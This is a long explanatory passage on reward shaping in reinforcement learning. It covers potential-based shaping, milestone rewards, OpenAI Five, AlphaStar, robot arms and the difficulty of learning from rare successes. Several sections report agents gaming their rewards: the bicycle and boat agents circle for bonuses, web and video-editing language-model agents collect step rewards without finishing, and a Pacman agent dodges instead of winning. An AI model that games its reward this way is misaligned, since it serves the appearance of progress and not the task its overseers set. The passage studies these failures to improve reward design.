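An agent that can collect a bonus repeatedly may earn more from it than from the outcome reward, even if the bonus is tiny. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned rewards on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

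Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with only a few states. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward thus gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can repeat this forever and collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal, which would end the rewards.

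Here, as with Sutton and Barto's piece-grabbing chess program, the bonus outweighs what the agent gives up by not finishing, and the resulting strategy isn't a human one. A well-known boat-racing agent failed in the same way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how it earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning, and circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly.

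Rewarding each milestone only once stops the circling, but it doesn't remove the bias toward the human route, because the agent in the two-route example already collected each of its milestones only once.

### Agents that collect milestones and don't finish

Language-model agents do something similar. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training them, describes web agents that earned a separate reward for each step. They kept filling in fields and never submitted the form.

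*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) measured the problem in agents that edit video. A judge scored the agent's intermediate steps, and training added this process reward to the outcome reward with a fixed weight. After the 30th update, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. On every type of task but one, it scored lower than an agent trained on outcomes alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 eased the problem, which suggests that the process reward was useful early on and harmful later. (The judge rated the quality of steps and had no fixed list of milestones, so this is a close relative of milestone reward and not a direct test of it.)

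Partial scores can rise without success simply because agents are making progress and haven't finished, so the comparison with outcome-only training is important. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents partial credit on long computer tasks to measure them, not to train them. The average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end of the run. Agents made progress even in runs that never solved the task, where every model's average was higher after three hours than after one.

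One remedy is to give the bonus only when the attempt succeeds. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, and rewarded tool use only if the final judgment was correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded whether or not the judgment was correct, and too little with outcome rewards alone.

The rule weakens the bias toward a human route without removing it. In the two-route example, the human route would earn $0.6 \times 1.6 = 0.96$, which is still more than the shortcut's 0.9. The human route now earns more when the total bonus exceeds 0.5, instead of 0.3. If every attempt fails, no attempt earns a bonus, so the agent gets the same reward as it would without milestones. For that reason, *What Broke & Why* warns against such a strict rule early in training.

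These agents collected too much of something, which is different from settling on a human method when a better one exists. An experiment with phone agents tests the second problem more directly. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed milestones written by people with milestones that a language model rewrites whenever the agent finds a better path, such as using a search bar instead of scrolling. The method rewards milestones strictly in order, so an agent that skips one gets no reward for the later ones, which should make a fixed list especially restrictive.

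The results show little sign that fixed human milestones held the model back. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 39.7% of the time after training on outcomes alone, 41.4% with fixed human milestones and 44.0% with adaptive ones. The gap between the two kinds of milestones is about three tasks. On a second benchmark, the fixed milestones did best, with 63.0% against 61.1% for the adaptive ones and 51.1% for outcomes alone. Human milestones therefore improved on outcome rewards on both benchmarks, and adapting them made no consistent difference for a model of this size. Zheng and colleagues also reduce the milestone reward during training, which would weaken any bias in the later stages.

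### Rewards that cancel out

The bicycle problem has an obvious fix, which is to charge the agent as much for riding away as it earns for riding toward the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

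$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding this extra reward, known as potential-based shaping, does not change which policies are optimal. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, the potential could rise by 3 with each step toward the goal. A step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3, so an agent that goes forward and back loses 2 overall.

The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an attempt that ends after $N$ steps. If $r_t$ is the original reward at step $t$, the total with shaping is

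$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big( r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains the potential of each state when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts cancel, so only the first and last potentials remain. The agent can't affect the first, $\Phi(s_0)$, because it hasn't acted yet. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, the last, $\Phi(s_N)$, is zero. Every strategy's total reward then changes by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the best and, as Klassen points out, near-optimal strategies stay near-optimal.

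In the two-route example, the designer could set the potential to 0.2 times the number of milestones reached. With no discounting, an agent on the human route gains 0.2 at each of the three milestones and then loses 0.6 when the attempt ends, whether or not the patch works. The human route then averages 0.6 and the shortcut averages 0.9, so the shortcut is the best strategy again.

The extra rewards still cancel out with discounting. The table shows them when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent reaches a milestone on each of its first three steps, and the attempt ends on the fourth.

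| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.1800 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1440 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.1134 |
| 4 (end) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.4374 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

This potential depends on what the agent has done so far, so the state has to include a record of it. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) proves that the theorem still holds if the potential depends on the whole history of states. Okudo and Yamada asked volunteers to name subgoals for navigation and robot tasks, and used a potential that rises each time the agent reaches one. Their agents learned faster than agents whose potential was high only at the subgoal, which lose the bonus as soon as they move on.

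### Why the potential must end at zero

If the designer leaves the potential at 0.6 when the attempt ends, the agent keeps all the reward it got for reaching milestones. The human route then earns 1.2, as it did with ordinary milestone rewards.

Grześ illustrates the error with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent receives $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.1, it learns to choose the first, even though that state's original reward is 0.

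The potential has to fall to zero at the end of every attempt, whether the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, so that the final step takes back the earlier gains. If only the extra reward on the final step were canceled, the agent would keep what it had collected before then. For example, a bug-fixing agent that hits its step limit after reproducing the bug must lose the reward for reproducing it. Otherwise, the agent could gain reward by reaching milestones and then letting time run out.

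### What the theorem leaves open

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer can assume more about how the environment works. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal. Not every ordinary milestone reward changes which strategy is best, either. In the two-route example, the human route earns only 0.75 at 0.05 per milestone, so the shortcut is still the better strategy.

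The theorem also doesn't show that potential-based shaping will help. It covers which policy is best, but not how fast an agent learns or what it has learned by the time training stops, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a constant to every potential makes no difference in the idealized theory, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which it measurably improved the training of neural networks.

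Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, and updates each estimate using the estimate for the next state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on these updates as raising the initial estimates for each state by its potential, $\Phi(s)$. So the potential affects exploration like a first guess, which experience can correct. Sutton and Barto similarly suggest putting prior knowledge into the initial value function.

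An agent with such a first guess may start by favoring the human route. Potential-based shaping keeps the reward from favoring that route permanently, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will try the shortcut within any particular amount of training.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help GRPO if GRPO scores each attempt by its total undiscounted reward and all attempts start from the same state. The shaping then adds the same constant to every attempt. This is why it doesn't change which strategy is best, but GRPO also removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average. Eight failed attempts still tie, however many milestones each one reached, and the agent still learns nothing from them. To benefit from the shaping, a training method has to use the rewards for individual steps before they cancel out in the total, as Q-learning does.

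Perhaps partly for these reasons, designers seldom use it. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, observe that most applications rely on hand-designed rewards that may be biased. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent is a prominent example. They also analyze when prior knowledge provably speeds up learning. In their method, the designer estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the true value must never exceed a fixed multiple of that estimate. The agent uses this limit to cap its own estimates, so it spends less time exploring places that can't be good enough. If it starts in the middle of a maze, a good estimate can rule out half of the maze.

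The guarantee depends on the designer not underrating any state too badly. If the designer estimates the value of a useful shortcut at zero, no multiple of that estimate will reach its true value. The agent would then keep its own estimate at zero and have little reason to continue exploring the shortcut.

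## How human guidance steers exploration: Dota 2, StarCraft II and robots

Even when the rewards favor the shortcut, an agent may never learn it, because early rewards influence what it tries next.

### How an agent settles on one route

In the bug-fixing example, the human route works 60% of the time with enough practice, and the shortcut works 90% of the time. If each of the three milestones is worth only 0.02, a fully trained agent would earn 0.66 on the human route and 0.90 on the shortcut.

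An untrained agent is bad at both routes. Suppose each route works 2% of the time at first, and the agent takes the shortcut in 20% of its attempts. If it always reaches the milestones on the human route, that route earns 0.08 on average and the shortcut earns 0.02. Training therefore makes the agent take the human route more often, and with practice its success rate there climbs to, say, 50%. Meanwhile, it tries the shortcut less and less and stays bad at it. The table shows what happens to the evidence about the shortcut if its success rate stays at 2%.

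| Share of attempts that take the shortcut | Chance that a batch of 64 attempts includes no shortcut | Average number of attempts per successful shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.001% | 250 |
| 1% | 53% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 50,000 |

Trying the shortcut occasionally doesn't help much, because the human route now earns 0.56 on average and the unpracticed shortcut earns only 0.02. Nearly every shortcut attempt therefore scores below average, and training makes the shortcut rarer. Training would begin to favor the shortcut only once it worked more than 56% of the time, and the agent would earn less than usual while practicing to reach that point.

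Recovery is also slow. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent takes the shortcut, and let $r_S$ and $r_H$ be what the shortcut and the human route earn at the agent's current skill. In plain policy-gradient training, the average push on the log-odds of taking the shortcut is proportional to

$$x(1-x)(r_S - r_H)$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is 0.16 when $x$ is 20%, but about 0.001 when $x$ is 0.1%. So even if the agent suddenly became good at the shortcut, training would push it back toward the shortcut about 160 times more weakly than if it had kept using it in a fifth of its attempts.

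With outcome rewards alone, both routes would have earned 0.02 at the start, and the agent could have improved at either one first by chance. The milestones make it more likely to improve at the human route first. Shrinking the milestone rewards further may not prevent this under GRPO, which scales up small differences in reward.

DeepMind had a similar problem with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it handles them badly and does worse, so training moves it back to ground units. Using aircraft well takes a precise series of choices over thousands of steps, and an agent that varies its actions at random is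 very unlikely to find one.

Many training methods include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its actions, but the bonus applies to each action separately. If a strategy needs 20 unusual actions in a row and each has a 10% chance, the agent will complete the sequence about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

Milestone rewards don't cause the problem in the aircraft example, since an agent rewarded only for winning gets stuck in the same way. A reward for building aircraft might even help by making it worthwhile for the agent to keep practicing with them.

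### People who went straight to the princess

Human players can miss rewards for a similar reason. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), 30 people played a simple game with a robot and a princess. They assumed the princess was the goal and went directly to her, which ended the game. They never explored the empty space, where the researchers had hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the people.

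The players didn't know about the hidden rewards, so heading for the princess was reasonable. A milestone reward for approaching her could also lead an agent to miss the hidden rewards, although Dubey and colleagues didn't test that.

Most of their experiments show how useful such assumptions are. In a larger game, players took 1.8 minutes on average to fetch a key and then open a door. When the researchers replaced the objects and ladders with plain colored blocks, the average rose to 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of 120 players reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everyone had with the normal graphics. When they also disguised the platforms and the empty space, players needed 20 minutes and wandered almost at random.

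A reinforcement learning agent starts without any of this knowledge. On a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, while an agent with a bonus for curiosity needed about 4 million. Two simpler methods were still far from solving it after 10 million steps. The same assumptions that made people miss the hidden rewards let them finish this ordinary game with over 99.9% fewer actions than the curiosity agent.

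### The rewards behind OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is the best-known agent to combine self-play with a long list of human-designed rewards. It plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy the main building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions in that time. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public.

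The team wrote the rewards at the start of the project from its own familiarity with the game, and later made only small changes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list them all. These are some of the main ones:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower |
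| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Losing a hero | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

The team deliberately penalized killing an enemy. A kill also brings gold and experience, which earn their own rewards, and the team judged the total too high without a deduction.

Heroes grow stronger over time and collect rewards faster, so the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. The reward for destroying a barracks starts out larger than the reward for winning, but falls to only 1.3 after half an hour. The team also subtracted the other side's average reward from each hero's, so that the two sides couldn't both gain by, for instance, leaving each other alone to collect gold.

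Berner and colleagues modeled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that the agent keeps the reward for gold after it spends or loses the gold, whereas under potential-based shaping it would lose that reward. The rewards may therefore have changed which strategy was best as well as which strategies the agent explored, and the Dota experiments can't separate the two effects.

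### Training on wins alone

OpenAI twice tried rewarding only the result. The first test used a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stalled for a while. It still reached the level of semi-professional players, with a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. OpenAI's best one-on-one agent, which had the extra rewards, was rated 90, though the 20-point gap may partly reflect more training or better settings.

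The second test used the full five-player game. Berner and colleagues rated these agents on a different TrueSkill scale, where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The agent that learned from wins and losses alone reached 155, compared with about 105 for a bot that followed hand-written rules and 254 for the version that beat the champions. The team had not expected learning from wins and losses alone to work so well, though this agent needed far more games than one with the extra rewards. It played the opening poorly but had learned to coordinate its fights toward the end.

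The champion version had far more computing power and ten months of development, so the 99-point gap between 155 and 254 doesn't measure the value of the extra rewards. We also can't predict from a small run that reached 155 how well training on wins alone would have done at full scale.

The five-player test also changed the agent's time horizon, which is how far ahead it weighs future rewards. With a horizon of $H$ seconds, a reward $t$ seconds away keeps about $e^{-t/H}$ of its value. The agent with the extra rewards had a horizon of 180 seconds, so a win half an hour away kept about 0.005% of its value. In the opening, that agent was learning almost entirely from gold, kills and other intermediate events. The agent that learned from wins alone had a horizon of an hour, so the same win kept 61%. Without a longer horizon, it would have had almost nothing to learn from in the opening.

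The team lengthened the main agent's horizon during training, eventually to 14 minutes. A win half an hour away then kept about 12% of its value, so the final result influenced the agent's decisions much more than it had at the start of training.

### Where OpenAI Five got stuck

OpenAI Five trained with an entropy bonus, and a moderate bonus sped up learning in small runs. The agents still got stuck several times. The Dota map has three lanes connecting the two bases, and human teams usually spread out across them. At one stage, the agents kept all five heroes in one lane and fought any opponents they met. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes.

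The team responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing them 0.15 for every second spent outside their assigned lane. The researchers were using a human idea of good play to break a habit that few people have. In a later test, agents trained without the penalty learned about as well, and Berner and colleagues concluded that it may not have been needed.

Roshan, a powerful monster that waits in one part of the map, caused a similar problem. Early in training, the agents always lost to it. By the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to go near it. The reward for the Aegis, an item that Roshan drops, was 5, the same as for winning the game, but agents that avoided Roshan couldn't collect it. The team solved this by randomizing Roshan's health during training, so that even weak agents sometimes won.

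Something similar happened with buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero. A hand-written rule controlled buyback until the team let the agent decide when to use it. The agent used it badly at first, then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused it. Its overall skill fell, so the team instead gave it control of buyback gradually, starting with a small share of training games.

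Hand-written rules still determined which items the heroes bought and the order in which they improved their abilities. Berner and colleagues say that letting the agent make each of these decisions raises the level of skill it could reach, and they believe that OpenAI Five could have become stronger without the remaining rules. They don't say the same about the rewards. A reward may discourage the agent from buying an unusual item, but a hand-written rule prevents it, however useful the item would be.

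An agent's training history can limit it even if its rewards are the same. After the match against OG, the team trained a second agent from scratch with the final versions of the game and software. This agent used about a fifth of the original's computing power and beat it in more than 98% of games. The original had gone through over twenty major changes to its network and the game, and its skill had leveled off below the new agent's. The reward had changed little, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

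One accidental discovery does suggest that the shaped reward kept training from finding a better policy. While fixing a bug, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero raised its win rate against the unaltered version to about 55%. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which the team believes is why training had missed the improvement. The gain was small, about one TrueSkill point.

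### How human was its play?

OpenAI says the rewards came mostly from figures that human players track during a game, such as gold and kills. After a few days of training, the agents had adopted basic human strategies. They also used an advanced one, giving up their own safest lane to control the opponent's. Professionals had developed this strategy only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said he had learned it after eight years of playing.

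But they also departed from human habits. They gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually leave until last. The final version moved its heroes around the map more often than people do and attacked more readily with heroes close to death. It also used its most powerful abilities sooner than people, who tend to save them for a better moment.

The agents' play became more human as they improved. Early on they relied on big group fights and had no way to recover if they fell behind. Later they learned to concentrate gold on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. Berner and colleagues think the rewards probably influenced this style, but it may also just be a good way to play. Agents can pick up human techniques without a reward for them. OpenAI had once used a special reward to teach creep blocking, which means standing in front of your own troops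 to slow them down, but a later agent learned to do it without that reward.

So the human-designed rewards didn't stop OpenAI Five from finding some unusual tactics and beating the best human team. We can't tell which strategies it would have found without those rewards, because OpenAI never trained an agent on wins alone at the same scale.

### Rewards for many human strategies

Before reinforcement learning began, DeepMind trained AlphaStar to imitate players from 971,000 human games. AlphaStar had no fixed list of rewards for gathering resources or destroying buildings. Its main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

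During reinforcement learning, DeepMind often rewarded the agent for following a strategy taken from one of those human games. The strategy consisted of the first 20 buildings and units the human player made, in order, and a record of what the player made over the whole game. The reward for the order depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If the human built A, B, C, D and the agent built A, C, D, the distance is 1, because adding B makes the lists match. In other training games, the agent was free to choose its own strategy.

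These rewards were for steps in a particular human method, but the method changed from game to game. When the program drew a strategy that used aircraft, the agent was rewarded for building them even while it still used them badly, so it got practice it would otherwise have missed. In the bug-fixing example, this would be like rewarding the usual routine in one attempt and the wrapper in another. The rewards still cover only strategies that some human has used.

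Throughout training, DeepMind also penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the policy that imitated people. This kept the agent trying a wide range of human play, but it also discouraged any departure from human play. Like OpenAI Five's rewards, the penalty changed both what the agent was maximizing and how it explored.

### What human data did for AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues tested these methods by adding them one at a time and rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

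| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

On the same scale, the game's own Very Easy bot scores 418 and its Elite bot scores 603. The agent with no human data was therefore much weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. Self-play was enough for AlphaGo Zero, but this agent learned almost nothing useful from it in the time available.

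Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points. DeepMind then included the penalty for departing from human play, which added another 380, probably because the agent without it stopped using many of the strategies it had learned from people. The human strategies added the last 140 points, but the rewards may not account for all of that gain, because the agent also received the chosen strategy as an input.

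These tests used one map and one match-up, and each stopped at 10 billion steps. An agent in the main 44-day run went through about 190 billion, based on the processing speed that Vinyals and colleagues give. With more training, an agent with no human data might have caught up, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, but it would have had to improve a great deal from its rating of 149.

The full AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of ranked players, though not clearly better than the best professionals. Its highest rating was 6,275, compared with about 6,335 for Dario Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project.

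There is some sign that human data limited AlphaStar. The software let it select any group of units anywhere on the map, and target places outside its camera view more accurately than people can. It didn't seem to use either ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human prior. This is only their interpretation, because they didn't report whether an agent without the penalty would have used these abilities.

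Another StarCraft II agent found an unusual strategy under similar constraints. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) used most of AlphaStar's methods, including rewards for human strategies and a penalty "to prevent RL policy deviating from humans". Their agent beat two champion players 2–0 each. In one match it built many Vikings, aircraft that can land, and used them to fight on the ground. Human players seldom do this, but some adopted the strategy after the match.

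In the same project, Wang and colleagues trained some agents purely to find weaknesses in the main one. When rewarded only for winning, these agents struggled to learn the reaper rush, an early attack that human players often use. They learned it after the researchers added a reward for following that strategy, and the main agent then learned to defend against the rush.

### Robots that learn both ways

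Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind trained an agent without human guidance at full scale until it stopped improving. Small robot tasks need little enough compute that researchers can train agents on them many times with several kinds of reward.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to a target. One version used a guiding reward, which penalized the arm at every step by the fingertip's distance from the target and added 1 for each step the fingertip was inside it. The other version, called minimum-time, gave −1 at every step until the fingertip came to rest on the target. The researchers trained each version 30 times on an easy task with a large target and on a hard one with a small target.

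The arms learned faster with the guiding reward, but those trained on the minimum-time reward performed better in the end. They reached the target about three times as fast on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed on it for longer.

To check whether the guiding reward simply favored different behavior, the researchers used it to score the minimum-time arms. These did about as well as the other arms on the easy task and better on the hard one. So on the hard task, training on the guiding reward had failed to find a policy that scored better on that same reward. This is close to a direct demonstration that guidance can lead learning to settle on a worse policy.

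The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions also differed in when an attempt ended. With the guiding reward, every attempt lasted 1,000 steps, while the minimum-time version stopped at the target, which may have given the arm more practice at reaching it. Distance to a target also isn't a human strategy in the sense that a debugging routine is. On two real robot arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster.

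More recent experiments give mixed results. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned faster when it was rewarded for the direction and size of its moves as well as receiving a penalty per step and a reward at the end, than when it received only the penalty and final reward. Over five training runs with each reward scheme, the final performance was the same.

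In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones that trained against each other with sparse, competitive rewards won 91% of their simulated races on average, more than drones with detailed rewards for how to fly. But when drones trained alone, sparse rewards seldom did better than detailed ones. Competition may help here for the same reason that self-play helps in Go.

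How often rewards arrive also matters. *AtomicRL* (2026) compared rewards for continuous progress with rewards for completing each subtask of a long robot task. The subtask rewards worked better with the project's own training method. The researchers think frequent rewards help a weak policy explore but later distract it from finishing the task.

An agent learning from sparse rewards also needs some early successes. Vasan and colleagues estimate that the untrained arm has to reach its target about 10 times in 20,000 steps for the minimum-time reward to work. They could often get enough successes by changing the time limit before the arm was reset. One real arm reached the target about 13 times with a three- or six-second limit but 8 times with a 30-second limit, probably because it spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions. The shorter limit improved exploration without specifying how the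 arm should move.

On harder tasks, random movement may never succeed. On some of the simulated robot tasks in *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025), an agent learned well from detailed rewards but failed when it was rewarded only for the result. It did better with these sparse rewards when it could also learn from a teacher policy that could already complete the task some of the time.

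## Why outcome rewards fail when success is near zero

A robot arm that moves at random will sometimes touch its target, but an agent can't rely on luck to complete a long task, because its chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

### The arithmetic of rare success

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, all of which have to go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability $q$. It then completes the task with probability $q^n$. An agent that is right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task in about 0.5% of its attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. (Real agents can often notice a mistake and undo it, so this is only a rough guide.)

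If the success rate is $p$, a group of 16 attempts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. The table also shows how many attempts the agent needs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no success | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 29 |
| 1% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 70,000 | 99.98% | About 210,000 |

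With outcome rewards, the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt fails, but the attempts still use computing time. *What Broke & Why* describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 updates because the model could not do the task at all. Hard problems are common even in ordinary training sets. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 32 attempts at each problem in a large math collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once.

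A very low success rate is still much better than none. With groups of 16 attempts, a 0.1% success rate produces a success in about one group in 63. If exactly one attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO scores it at +3.9 and each failure at −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. At a success rate of 1 in 70,000, only about one group in 4,400 contains a success.

### What a halfway milestone changes

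If the designer adds a reward for completing the first 25 of the 50 steps, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time earns it in one attempt out of 265. The share of groups that give the agent something to learn from rises from 0.02% to 5.9%. For an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, the share rises from 8% to 70%.

The larger benefit comes later. Once the agent reliably reaches the halfway point, it needs luck only for the remaining 25 steps, so it completes the task about once in 265 attempts instead of once in 70,000. One hopeless search has become two manageable ones. With $m$ evenly spaced milestones, the expected wait for a first success at every stage falls from $q^{-n}$ attempts to about

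$$m \, q^{-n/m}$$

Five milestones would reduce the wait from 70,000 attempts to 47, not counting the practice needed to make each stage reliable.

This calculation assumes that the milestone is on a route that works. If it's on a dead end, the agent learns to go there and succeeds no more often than before. The milestone also doesn't help the agent learn routes that skip it. That hardly matters for a short, easy route. With ten steps and an 80% chance of getting each one right, the agent would succeed 11% of the time, which is often enough to learn the route from outcome rewards alone. The agent is most likely to miss strategies that are hard to find by luck and that the designer doesn't know about.

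### How much shaping can save in theory

The reduction can be just as large in formal models of learning. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes a simplified language model that writes an answer of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each from $k$ options. In the worst case, the number of reward checks needed to learn from outcome rewards grows like $k^N$. If the model can check its answer after every token, the number grows like $Nk$. With ten options and five tokens, that is 50 checks instead of 100,000, leaving out factors that depend on how clearly the right tokens stand out and how accurate the model has to be.

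Outcome rewards work much better when the model starts with some ability. If it already gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of checks needed grows like $1/\alpha$, however long the answer is. In a simulation, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested questions that the starting model almost never got right. Rewarding each token improved its answers, while outcome rewards left its success rate at zero.

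However, the proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer and that the checker never makes a mistake. Every successful attempt must then produce the same tokens, so rewarding those tokens can't steer the model away from a better route. The result therefore doesn't show how much milestones limit a model when there are several routes.

Outcome rewards don't always require exponentially many attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that needs a number of attempts proportional to the cube of the number of steps, multiplied by a measure of how varied the possible situations are. Unlike GRPO, it explores by treating routes as promising until it has evidence against them. However, it has to solve an optimization problem that is impractical for large networks. For an agent that writes text, every different opening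 is also a new situation, so the measure of variety can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

The same paper gives an example in which learning from the total reward is hard for a reason other than delay. The task has only two steps and the learner has an exact model of what each action leads to, but the reward depends on $d$ features in a complicated way. A learner given only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$, while one given the reward for each step needs about $d^2$.

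Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, address the halfway milestone almost directly. They split each attempt into $m$ equal segments and give the learner feedback after each one. If the feedback is a thumbs up or down, the reward lost during learning includes a factor of about

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step. When $H r_{\max}$ is 20, this factor is about 22,000 with one verdict per attempt and 148 with two. But if the learner receives a numerical total for each segment, splitting the attempt barely helps.

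The difference arises because a very bad attempt almost always gets a thumbs down, even if one action in it was slightly better than usual, whereas a numerical total would reflect that improvement. A pass-or-fail reward likewise misses small improvements when success is near zero. Du and colleagues' segments also measure the task's real reward, so a person doesn't have to guess which intermediate events matter.

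In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) study subgoals that the agent can reach only once per attempt. They measure computation instead of counting attempts, and assume that each action always has the same result. In value iteration, a standard planning method, each pass over the states spreads information about a reward back by one step. An agent eight steps from the goal therefore needs eight passes if only the goal is rewarded, but three if there are rewarded subgoals at most three steps apart. The agent still finds the shortest path if all routes go through the same subgoals, but it may settle for a longer one if different routes have different subgoals.

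An agent was also trained on a small version of Pacman, where the player wins by eating every food pellet without being caught by a ghost. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and -10 for losing. The table shows how often the agent won after different amounts of training.

| Extra reward | 500 games | 1,000 games | 2,500 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
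| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The agent must eat every pellet to win. Rewarding it for eating pellets made learning much faster and had little effect on the final win rate. The survival reward led the agent to dodge the ghost instead of finishing the game, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles.

Gupta and colleagues, whose method uses a designer's estimates of future reward to limit exploration, work out the saving in attempts. Over $T$ attempts, the main part of their upper limit on lost reward is proportional to

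$$H \beta \tilde{V}_{\max} \sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}| \, |A| \, T}$$
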